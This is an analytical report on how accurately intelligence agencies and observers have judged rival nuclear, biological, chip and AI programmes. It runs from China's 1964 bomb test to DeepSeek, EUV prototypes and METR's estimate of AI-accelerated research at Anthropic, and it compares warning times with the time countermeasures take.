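If analysts misjudge one of these dates badly enough, the result will be wrong even if the others are exact. American analysts made this mistake with China in 1964.

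The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*, dated 26 August 1964, correctly judged from new photographs that Lop Nor in western China was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. The CIA expected the device to use plutonium from the only Chinese reactor it had identified, at Baotou. It thought the reactor had started in late 1963 at the earliest and that a device would take at least another 18 months, which meant mid-1965 at the earliest. The CIA recognised that it would be odd to prepare a site so far ahead of the device, but other Chinese projects had progressed unevenly, and it concluded that the test would probably come after the end of 1964.

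China tested its bomb on 16 October, 51 days later, using uranium-235 instead of plutonium. Hughes (1964), in *The Chinese Test*, explained to the Secretary of State why American analysts had not expected this. They had judged from photographs taken in 1959 and again in 1963 that the uranium enrichment building at Lanzhou was not operating. It looked complete from outside by 1963, but most experts thought China would need a second building or another process to produce weapons-grade uranium. China had in fact been making it at Lanzhou since January 1964.

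One day before the Chinese test, Chamberlain (1964), in the CIA memo *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, withdrew the August judgement and warned that a test could come at any time. A second look at Baotou had shown that the reactor might have started earlier than analysts thought in August. The memo was still wrong about the fissile material, but it gave more weight to the test site, which was the better evidence.

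Earlier estimates had erred in the other direction. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, report that the CIA expected a test in 1963 and the Air Force thought it might come as early as late 1961. According to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963), even ordinary difficulties would delay the test until late 1964 or 1965. That range included the actual date, although the analysts had based it on the wrong material. The 1963 estimate is a counterexample to the claim by the Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group, that American intelligence has never accurately predicted when a hostile state would go nuclear. But it was right by luck, and the analysts moved away from it as they learned more.

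The Chinese historian Zhan (2007) judges the Americans less harshly in *The United States Intelligence Community's Assessment and Forecast of China's Nuclear Weapon*, concluding that they were clearly wrong about the material but understood the general outline of the Chinese programme. That outline was enough for planning purposes. Burr and Richelson show that on 29 September the State Department said publicly that the United States had anticipated a Chinese bomb and planned for it.

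### Iraq, Syria and Iran

In his memo on China, Hughes noted that a plant separating uranium with electromagnets could escape detection. He considered it a more likely source of China's uranium than centrifuges or a second building like the one at Lanzhou, although the United States had given up the method, which was expensive and inefficient. Iraq chose this method in the 1980s, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites, but Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that the inspection system largely missed the secret programme. American intelligence knew that Iraq wanted a bomb but not how large the project was. Inspectors found the electromagnetic equipment in the summer of 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let them in.

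The next error was a false alarm in October 2002, when American agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could probably make a weapon between 2007 and 2009 if it had to produce its own fissile material. They relied heavily on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for rockets. In 2004, after the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

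In Syria, American agencies waited for stronger evidence. Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001 with North Korean help. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images but did not recognise it as a reactor, because the Syrians had hidden its distinctive shape with extra walls and a roof. In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the United States photographs taken inside the building. American agencies then had high confidence that it was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, about five months after sharing the photographs.

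Two Iranian enrichment sites became known well before they began enriching uranium. An exiled opposition group revealed the one at Natanz in August 2002, and enrichment began there in April 2006. Part of that gap arose because Iran suspended the work for a time under agreements with European governments. The American, British and French leaders exposed a second site, inside a mountain at Fordow, in September 2009, and Iran began enriching there around the end of 2011. American officials said they had known about Fordow for several years before it was made public.

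Between 2005 and 2007, American agencies barely changed their assessment of Iran's nuclear capability but greatly changed their assessment of its intent, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”* (2008). In 2005 they were highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. In 2007 they were highly confident that it had stopped its weapons work in the autumn of 2003, so they had taken about four years to reach that judgement.

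### Biological weapons behind civilian doors

Soviet biological weapons facilities were harder to recognise from satellites than nuclear reactors or test sites, because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its work on them, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

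Western agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, and they had some evidence. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed this for years. Western governments underestimated the programme for about 16 years, until people who had worked in it described it to them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed its true scale. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, reached the United States in 1992 and described an organisation with tens of thousands of staff.

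### How long detection took

The table shows how long after its start each activity was detected, and how much time then remained before it produced a result. The rows do not all measure the same thing, because each uses the most informative events with known dates.

| Case | Starting point | Detection or correction | Delay | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, overestimated | Army gives up on it, 1942 | Strasbourg papers, November 1944 | Over 2 years | – |
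| Soviet bomb, expected too late | All-out effort, August 1945 | Report locating a research centre, February 1946 | 6 months | 42 months to the test |
| China's uranium, missed | Weapons-grade output, January 1964 | Analysis of the test, October 1964 | 9 months | None |
| Iraq 1991, missed | Secret enrichment effort, about 1982 | Inspectors, summer 1991 | About 9 years | Unknown |
| Iraq 2002, false alarm | Estimate, October 2002 | Survey group's report, autumn 2004 | 2 years | – |
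| Al Kibar, identified late | Construction, about 2001 | Photographs, spring 2007 | About 6 years | Probably months |
| Natanz, found early | Construction, about 2001 | Public disclosure, August 2002 | 1–2 years | 44 months to enrichment |
| Fordow, found early | Construction, about 2006 | Public disclosure, September 2009 | At most 3 years | About 27 months to enrichment |
| Soviet biological weapons, scale missed | Expansion, about 1973 | Defector, October 1989 | About 16 years | None |

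An average of these delays would mean little. Historians are more likely to write about intelligence failures than successes, which makes detection look slower than it usually was. The table also leaves out any programme that nobody ever discovered, which has the opposite effect. Agencies may also have known about some sites long before any government spoke about them.

The time left to respond varied as much as the delay in detection. American analysts had 42 months after locating part of the Soviet project, but they did not make full use of that time because they misjudged when the bomb would be ready. In Syria, the delay was long and the reactor was nearly ready, so Israel had only a few months to act.

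### Which way the errors run

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's 2014 article *Misestimation* looks for a pattern in American estimates of other states' nuclear programmes. An earlier conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It classifies American estimates of each programme as too high, too low or correct, and tests whether policy, culture, organisations or institutions explain the errors. Overestimates were the most common. Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, puts the number at nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

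The main explanation was that analysts tended to see more danger in countries towards which their government's policy was already hostile. Montgomery's example was North Korea. American warnings about a secret uranium programme there grew more urgent in 2002 as relations worsened, and in 2010 he considered those warnings dubious. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall with what it said were 2,000 working centrifuges. The programme existed, though the 2002 warnings may still have exaggerated its progress. A count of overestimates can therefore go out of date when a state reveals something new, and with only 16 cases, reclassifying two or three would change the overall result.

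Analysts also had a professional reason to lean towards the worst case. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that those studying the Soviet Union thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to too much insurance. The invasion of Iraq showed that an overestimate can do far more harm than that.

Later research is more favourable to the agencies. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy rose from poor in the late 1950s to high in the 1960s, which the study attributes to analysts learning from their early mistakes. This is compatible with Montgomery and Mount's findings, because predicting whether a country will seek a bomb is a different task from estimating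 how far it has got. Predicting whether a country will seek one may also be easier, since most never do.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. It finds that the agencies did not usually exaggerate the danger unless they expected an arms race, and that more information about intentions did not in itself make them more accurate. Agencies could also underestimate the danger. In 1969 British intelligence promised six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground test, but made an exception for an explosion meant only as a demonstration, which India might conceal. The British gave no such warning before India carried out an underground test, which it called peaceful, in May 1974.

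These studies measure whether assessments were right, not how quickly agencies detected a programme. American and Chinese officials both talk of an AI race, so if the finding about arms races applies to AI, each side is more likely to exaggerate the other's progress than to miss it.

### Why good evidence led to bad estimates

Analysts did best when they could watch a known facility. They were right about when Lop Nor would be ready, and they had years of notice at Natanz and Fordow. Intentions were harder to judge in Iran and Iraq, though American estimates in the 1960s show that analysts could judge intentions correctly. Analysts made their worst errors about capability when they had not found a site, such as the uranium mines in the Urals, or had misunderstood one they had found, such as the plant at Lanzhou.

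In the Soviet and Chinese cases, analysts let one firm assumption override other evidence. They gave the ore surveys more weight than the calcium shipments because the surveys looked like solid science. They gave more weight to their belief that China would use plutonium than to evidence of a test site that was almost ready. Analysts also expected rivals to use methods that the analysts themselves knew. They did not think that China could enrich uranium in a single building of that kind, or that Iraq would revive a method the Americans had abandoned.

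Past mistakes also influenced later estimates. Five weeks after the first Soviet test, US Air Force intelligence reported that the Soviets could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States. According to Burr, this had little to do with reality, because the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. After missing most of Iraq's programme in 1991, American agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had one, and they were then slow to call Al Kibar part of a weapons programme. *Article Review 119* (Bakich 2019) reviews Cullen Nutt's study of how such failures influence later nuclear judgements. The sequence is consistent with that influence, but other causes also contributed. In 2002 the White House was pressing the case against Iraq, and in 2007 the missing plutonium plant was a good reason for doubt regardless of earlier mistakes.

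### How far the comparison with AI holds

Allison and Herzog explain that nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because producing them usually requires large plants or gives off detectable traces, whereas a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. AI chips are the closest equivalent, since they are scarce and large numbers of them need a lot of power. But most of them do ordinary commercial work, and their owners can switch them to other work without moving them. Physics also sets limits on the amount of uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, while better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability. The Soviet case is also a warning against assuming that export controls have left a rival short of chips, which would repeat the reasoning of March 1948.

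AI has no equivalent of the nuclear test explosion, because a developer can test a dangerous model without anyone outside noticing. Radioactive particles detected in September 1949 proved that the Soviets had a bomb, and Moscow could not have stopped the particles from spreading. Even then, the proof came after the bomb worked, so it settled the argument about when the Soviets would get one but gave no warning.

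Civilian and military AI work can share the same buildings, chips and staff, which makes the Soviet biological programme a better comparison than a nuclear one. Satellites could photograph the Soviet institutes but could not show which work inside was for weapons. Allison and Herzog describe a nuclear strategy called hedging, in which a state builds up civilian technology and puts off the decision to make a weapon. Any country with a large commercial AI industry is in a similar position, even if it never planned to be, and outsiders would have to learn of a later decision to build weapons from people or documents.

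AI projects also move faster than nuclear ones. Fordow became public roughly halfway between the start of construction and the start of enrichment, leaving more than two years to respond. If outsiders also detected a 12-month AI project at its halfway point, they would have six months. They might detect it later than that, because agencies don't collect and interpret evidence faster when a project is shorter. Most published estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, so a delay of nine months, which was short by nuclear standards, could be longer than the entire American lead.

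The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI developers disclose more of their work. By March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. Chinese AI developers publish papers and let anyone download many of their models, and American developers sell access to theirs. Analysts can therefore check an estimate within months, when the next model comes out, whereas those who misjudged Iraq found out only after a war. If practice improved nuclear assessments in the 1960s, it should improve AI assessments faster. But analysts get this practice only on released models, so they could become very good at judging those while learning little about the ones a government keeps secret.

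## How accurate estimates of Chinese AI and chips have been

Since 2023, a Chinese phone chip, a language model and a secret chipmaking machine have surprised American observers. Enough information is now public to compare what people expected before each surprise with what happened afterwards.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Investors did not react until 27 January, when Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or $589 billion, partly because they feared that developers would need fewer chips. The shares rose about 9% the next day but were still roughly 10% below their price before the fall. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry, as Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

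The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that signs of DeepSeek's rise were visible to anyone who knew where to look. In 2023, when DeepSeek was founded, Chinese media described its ambition to build human-level AI and its new 1,950-square-metre office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. The company is based in Hangzhou, which offered AI developers the country's largest computing voucher programme, worth up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's models, and some Pentagon staff reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

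Most of these signs would have fitted dozens of Chinese start-ups. The vouchers were especially weak evidence about DeepSeek, because they help companies rent chips and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been buying Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021. The technical signs were better. Specialists could read the V2 paper from May 2024, and V2's low price started a price war among China's largest technology companies. In November DeepSeek released a preview of R1. On 15 December, 11 days before V3 came out, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, named DeepSeek on American television as a Chinese developer that seemed to have caught up.

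Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them, and The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not warned them, though it acknowledged that this is hard to know because so much of the agencies' work is classified. Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief soon after the market fell that he would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had missed DeepSeek. He based this on how markets and policymakers had reacted. That is weak evidence, because officials sometimes ignore warnings or never read them.

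### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek estimated the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, assuming that each chip rented for $2 an hour. The estimate excluded the cost of buying the chips and of earlier research. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800 chips used in the run would have cost about $61 million. Mok cites unnamed experts who thought DeepSeek's total investment could exceed $1 billion. Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with American companies' spending on whole data centres.

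Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that month that V3 cost roughly what one should have expected. He assumed that the cost of training a model of given ability fell about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the best American models of the previous year, which he thought accounted for another factor of two. A developer following the trend would therefore spend about an eighth as much as those models had cost. He said one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $45 million, an eighth would be $5.6 million. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favours export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. But if his assumptions are right, the main surprise was that a Chinese company was the first to reach the expected cost.

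The figure 50,000 appears in three estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock, but it refers to different chips in each. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Mok gives 50,000 H800s, plus 10,000 older A100s. SemiAnalysis estimated 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, each equivalent to 0.15 of an H100, the SemiAnalysis estimate comes to 24,500 H100-equivalents, about half of Wang's figure.

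In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000 on 512 H800s, and that it had used A100s for preparatory experiments. A senior American official had told Reuters that June that DeepSeek also had large volumes of H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nobody has published an inventory of DeepSeek's chips, so outsiders know much more about its methods than about its total compute.

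### Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. Within a week the Canadian firm TechInsights had taken the phone apart and found that SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. The number labels a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers mean denser and usually faster chips. American export rules of October 2022 were meant to keep Chinese factories from making chips this advanced. Usher recalled that the phone "shocked people".

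Yet TechInsights had reported in July 2022, 13 months before the phone and three months before the export rules, that SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining. Mining chips are small and simple, so observers could reasonably doubt that SMIC could make a phone processor in the same way. They had less reason to assume that the rules would keep SMIC from reaching 7 nanometres, since it had already done so.

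In September 2023 Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Huawei later sold millions of phones containing them. Whether SMIC could make large AI chips in volume is harder to judge, because Huawei used Taiwanese dies in at least some of its Ascend chips.

Expectations then rose too high. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC hoped to make 5-nanometre chips for Huawei that year, but Huawei's next flagship phone, released in November, still had a 7-nanometre processor. TechInsights did not find a denser SMIC process until December 2025, and judged it less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. TSMC had been mass-producing 5-nanometre chips since 2020.

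### The lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced factories depend on, and it has never sold one to China. In April 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. But *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it, some working under false names.

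The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Analysts had thought China would need a decade to match the West, so Reuters concluded that it might be years ahead of their expectations. However, making a working chip with a prototype would not mean that China had matched the West. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines appeared in 2019. If China also took 18 years, it would reach that stage in 2043, though its engineers have an existing machine to copy. The analysts' estimate of a decade could still be right, or even too short.

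This project also left public traces. A team led by a former ASML scientist filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and in March 2025 a state institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. An analyst could have inferred a serious effort from these traces, but not that the machine already worked, which Reuters learned from people familiar with the project.

American officials have also suspected that complete EUV machines reached China. ASML responded with a list of 314 working machines and 26 retired ones, none of them in mainland China, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). The list does not rule out a trade in parts, and Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen team salvaged components from older ASML machines.

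In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the prototype as having made no chips. Fouquet told investors in October that China had "a very, very long way to go" (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*, 2026). In November he said that the lack of EUV machines left China's advanced chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind. A 凤凰网 headline changed this claim to say that China needed 10 to 15 more years to catch up (*中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年*, 2026). Fouquet has a commercial interest in the question, because he opposes tighter limits on ASML's sales to China.

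The older machines that ASML may still sell to China use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the silicon. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expected China to make its own immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. About a month later The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing them, and ASML's shares fell more than 7%. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents this as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

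China's production of immersion DUV machines may not mean the forecast was wrong. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that the manufacturer planned to make 5 machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, while ASML expected to ship about 130 in 2026 alone. Some critical parts still came from Japan, and chipmakers may need many months to approve a new machine for production. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) calls the next step "limited commercial deployment". If 20 machines were running reliably in Chinese factories by the end of 2027, the forecast would look much too slow.

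### Statements by officials and executives

Public claims about who leads in AI often lack a number or a date. The table compares some of the more specific claims with later evidence, mainly Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of 7 months since 2023 (range 4 to 14). These are prominent claims, not a random sample.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Later evidence | Error about China |
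|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Eric Schmidt, then chair of a Pentagon advisory board | China catches up in AI by 2020 and is ahead by 2025 | American models have led Epoch AI's index since 2023 | Too high |
| March 2021 | National commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt | China could overtake the United States within a decade | Not due until 2031 | Open |
| October 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan, former US Air Force software chief | The United States has in effect already lost | As for 2017 | Too high |
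| September 2023 | Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary | No evidence of 7-nanometre chips at scale | Millions of phones; AI chips unclear | Too low for phones |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | The United States is two to three years ahead | A lag of 4 to 14 months | Too low |
| December 2024 | Schmidt | China has caught up in the past six months | A lag of at least 4 months | Too high |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | V3 is close to American models 7 to 10 months older | An average lag of 7 months | About right |
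| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | China is three to six months behind | 3 or 7 months for a leading Chinese model in July | Plausible |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia | China is "nanoseconds" behind | About 8 months in an official test in May 2026 | Too high |

In seven months, Schmidt went from saying the US led China by two to three years to saying it had no lead. The measured gap was between those two estimates throughout. Several speakers also had a stake in export policy. Huang wanted permission to sell chips to China, and Amodei wanted stricter controls.

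The 2017 and 2021 statements were about AI in general, so language models are only a partial test of them. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Chinese companies were already world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. Schmidt's early forecast was closer to the truth for those technologies.

### How Chinese executives judged the gap

No Chinese government estimate of American progress appears to be public, but Chinese executives have publicly estimated how far behind China is. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April 2024 that it was about two years behind. In March 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the developer 01.AI, said that the gap had shrunk from between six and nine months to about three months in some core technologies. By the later measurements, Tsai overestimated the gap and Lee slightly underestimated it. The Chinese executives'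 estimates changed much as Schmidt's had, presumably because executives in both countries were reacting to the same released models.

Liang gave a more useful estimate in a July 2024 interview. He thought the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training, and the other to less efficient use of data. Mok cites the figure as a shortage of compute, but Liang derived it from a gap in methods. An analyst who made the same mistake would have expected export controls to preserve an advantage that DeepSeek was already removing with better methods.

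Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that the United States exaggerated his company's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind. He too had a motive, since looking weak might discourage further sanctions. None of these executives estimated American developers' unreleased models.

### The annual threat assessments

The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), an unclassified report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, said that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It noted the rapid appearance of many Chinese models, but its technology pages did not name DeepSeek, which had released R1 two months earlier.

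A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and repeated the 2030 aim. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observes that AI had a much larger place in this edition than in those of 2024 and 2025. But the report's pages on AI give no estimate of the capability lag, the number of chips or when China might catch up.

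Later events can hardly disprove judgements about China's aims, because China may have aimed to overtake the United States even if the United States still leads in 2030. The most testable passage is about chips. In 2025 the agencies expected China to struggle to make 7-nanometre chips in high quality and high volume without EUV machines. SMIC's slow progress since then fits that forecast, but the agencies did not define "high volume", so an output of either 200,000 or 800,000 AI chips a year could count as confirmation.

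The agencies do publish numbers on other subjects. In the 2026 edition, they projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They may have similar figures for Chinese AI in classified reports. The Cipher Brief's article recommends that the agencies brief the public every year on progress in important technologies, which would give outsiders more to check.

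### Where the errors lay

Most American observers underestimated China before each surprise, and some overestimated it afterwards, expecting, for example, 5-nanometre chips in 2024 or models as good as the best American ones. They underestimated DeepSeek's methods and how fast it would catch up, but its compute is still in dispute. With the phone chip and the EUV prototype, they underestimated how quickly Chinese engineers could work around export controls.

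Observers corrected themselves quickly when they had a product to examine. TechInsights identified the process behind Huawei's chip in less than a week, and investors noticed DeepSeek about a month after V3 came out. The EUV prototype stayed out of public view for most of a year, until insiders talked to reporters, and outsiders still can't inspect it. A model that a Chinese developer kept for internal use would be more like the prototype, because outsiders would have no product to examine.

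The public record probably makes underestimates look more common than they were, because a surprising success attracts more attention than a failure. For example, DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips did not cause the stock market to fall. The record also leaves out whatever intelligence agencies told leaders in secret. They may have known about the Shenzhen machine before Reuters did, and no declassified document shows whether they had warned anyone about DeepSeek.

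## Warning time against response time

Some countermeasures take effect within days and others take years, so a warning that comes early enough for one can be far too late for another. Past cases give a rough idea of how long each one takes.

### How long countermeasures take

Chip export controls take legal effect quickly. The American rules of October 2022 took effect within two weeks, but Washington took a year to bar Nvidia's redesigned chips. The rival also keeps the chips it already has. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that developers had trained frontier models on recent generations of chips for roughly four years. IFP expects this period to shorten, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year instead of every two or three. If chips stay useful for the same number of generations, four years would become 16 to 24 months. But a country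 that can't buy newer chips might keep using its old ones for longer.

A state can speed up its own programme by moving chips from serving customers to research, which might take three months. If it needs a new gigawatt site, building one takes 12 to 43 months, according to Epoch AI. The time needed to secure model weights is harder to estimate, because no developer is known to have reached RAND's highest security level. Limiting who can copy the weights might take six months, and setting up isolated servers with vetted components might take three years.

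President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave agencies 30 days to start several measures to harden networks. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) lists among them a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Meeting the deadline would not prove that any network had become safer. An earlier reform, which President Biden began in May 2021, gave agencies until September 2024, 40 months later, to adopt systems that check every user and device, even inside their own networks.

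The best-known case of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, software that damaged Iranian centrifuges at Natanz. The New York Times reported that the United States began the operation in 2006 and carried it out with Israel. An early version was circulating by November 2007, but the damage Stuxnet is best known for, to about 1,000 centrifuges, came around the end of 2009.

Military strikes have been faster. Israel's cabinet approved an attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in October 1980, and the air force carried it out in June 1981. In June 2025 the United States bombed Fordow nine days after Israel began its own air campaign against Iran. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how long leaders would hesitate before striking China or the United States.

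The quickest negotiation in the table produced the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was working ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences took 35 months to come into force after talks opened in November 1969. An AI agreement could take longer, because inspectors would need a new way to check what chips are doing.

The last column of the table adds time to assess and decide. The low figure includes one month, for a government that has prepared. The high figure includes six months, with four for a study like the Super Intelligence Force's and two for leaders to decide. Both allowances are assumptions. In the Al Kibar case, assessment, decision and strike together took about five months.

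| Countermeasure | Months to act | Basis | Months in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips not yet delivered | 1–12 | American rules of 2022 and 2023 | 2–18 |
| Export controls, once chips are installed | 16–48 | IFP; the low figure is conjecture | 17–54 |
| Speeding up one's own programme | 3–43 | Conjecture; Epoch AI's range for a new site | 4–49 |
| Securing model weights | 6–36 | Conjecture | 7–42 |
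| Hardening networks | 1–40 | Orders of 2026 and 2021 | 2–46 |
| Covert sabotage | 12–48 | Stuxnet | 13–54 |
| Military strike | 1–8 | Fordow in 2025; Osirak | 2–14 |
| Negotiation | 10–35 | Hotline; missile agreements | 11–41 |

### Three ways a rival could get there

How much warning a state gets depends on what the rival still needs. The following scenarios use assumed dates, counted from month 0.

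If the rival needs a new gigawatt data centre, building it takes 24 months. Training and testing take another six, so the model becomes dangerous in month 30. Analysts recognise the site in month 6, which gives 24 months' warning.

**Better methods.** The rival's existing chips can perform a training run only a tenth as large as the capability requires today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast better methods reduce that requirement, mostly between threefold and tenfold a year. The scenario assumes the tenfold rate, which lets the rival produce the model by month 12. At the threefold rate, it could do so by month 25. The first specific evidence is a leak in month 9, when the final run begins, so the warning time is three months.

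**Automated research.** The capability is 24 months away at the rival's ordinary rate, but AI begins to do so much of the research that the pace of progress doubles and the model arrives in month 12. Outsiders learn of the change in month 8, so they have four months' warning. These assumptions come from what is known about Anthropic.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how its models had progressed from writing short pieces of code to editing entire files on their own. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, provided stronger evidence on 5 November, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).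 The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

An outside rival would have had trouble detecting this acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so counting Anthropic's chips would not have revealed it. The test scores also included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a public model, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure on the same company index was 1.9, and METR attributed the difference to its use of the unreleased models. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that outsiders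 struggle to judge the rate because most research happens inside the companies (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index measures tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on work that is less clearly defined. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

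In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks a speed-up of roughly that size is plausible. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that if overall progress has doubled without faster growth in compute, Anthropic must be finding better methods two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. She calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

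Cunningham and colleagues found in September that AI progress was not yet feeding on itself in this way. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a developer's staff and compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified form, their test is:

**Loop strength = rise in research productivity per index point × index points gained from better methods × return to research**

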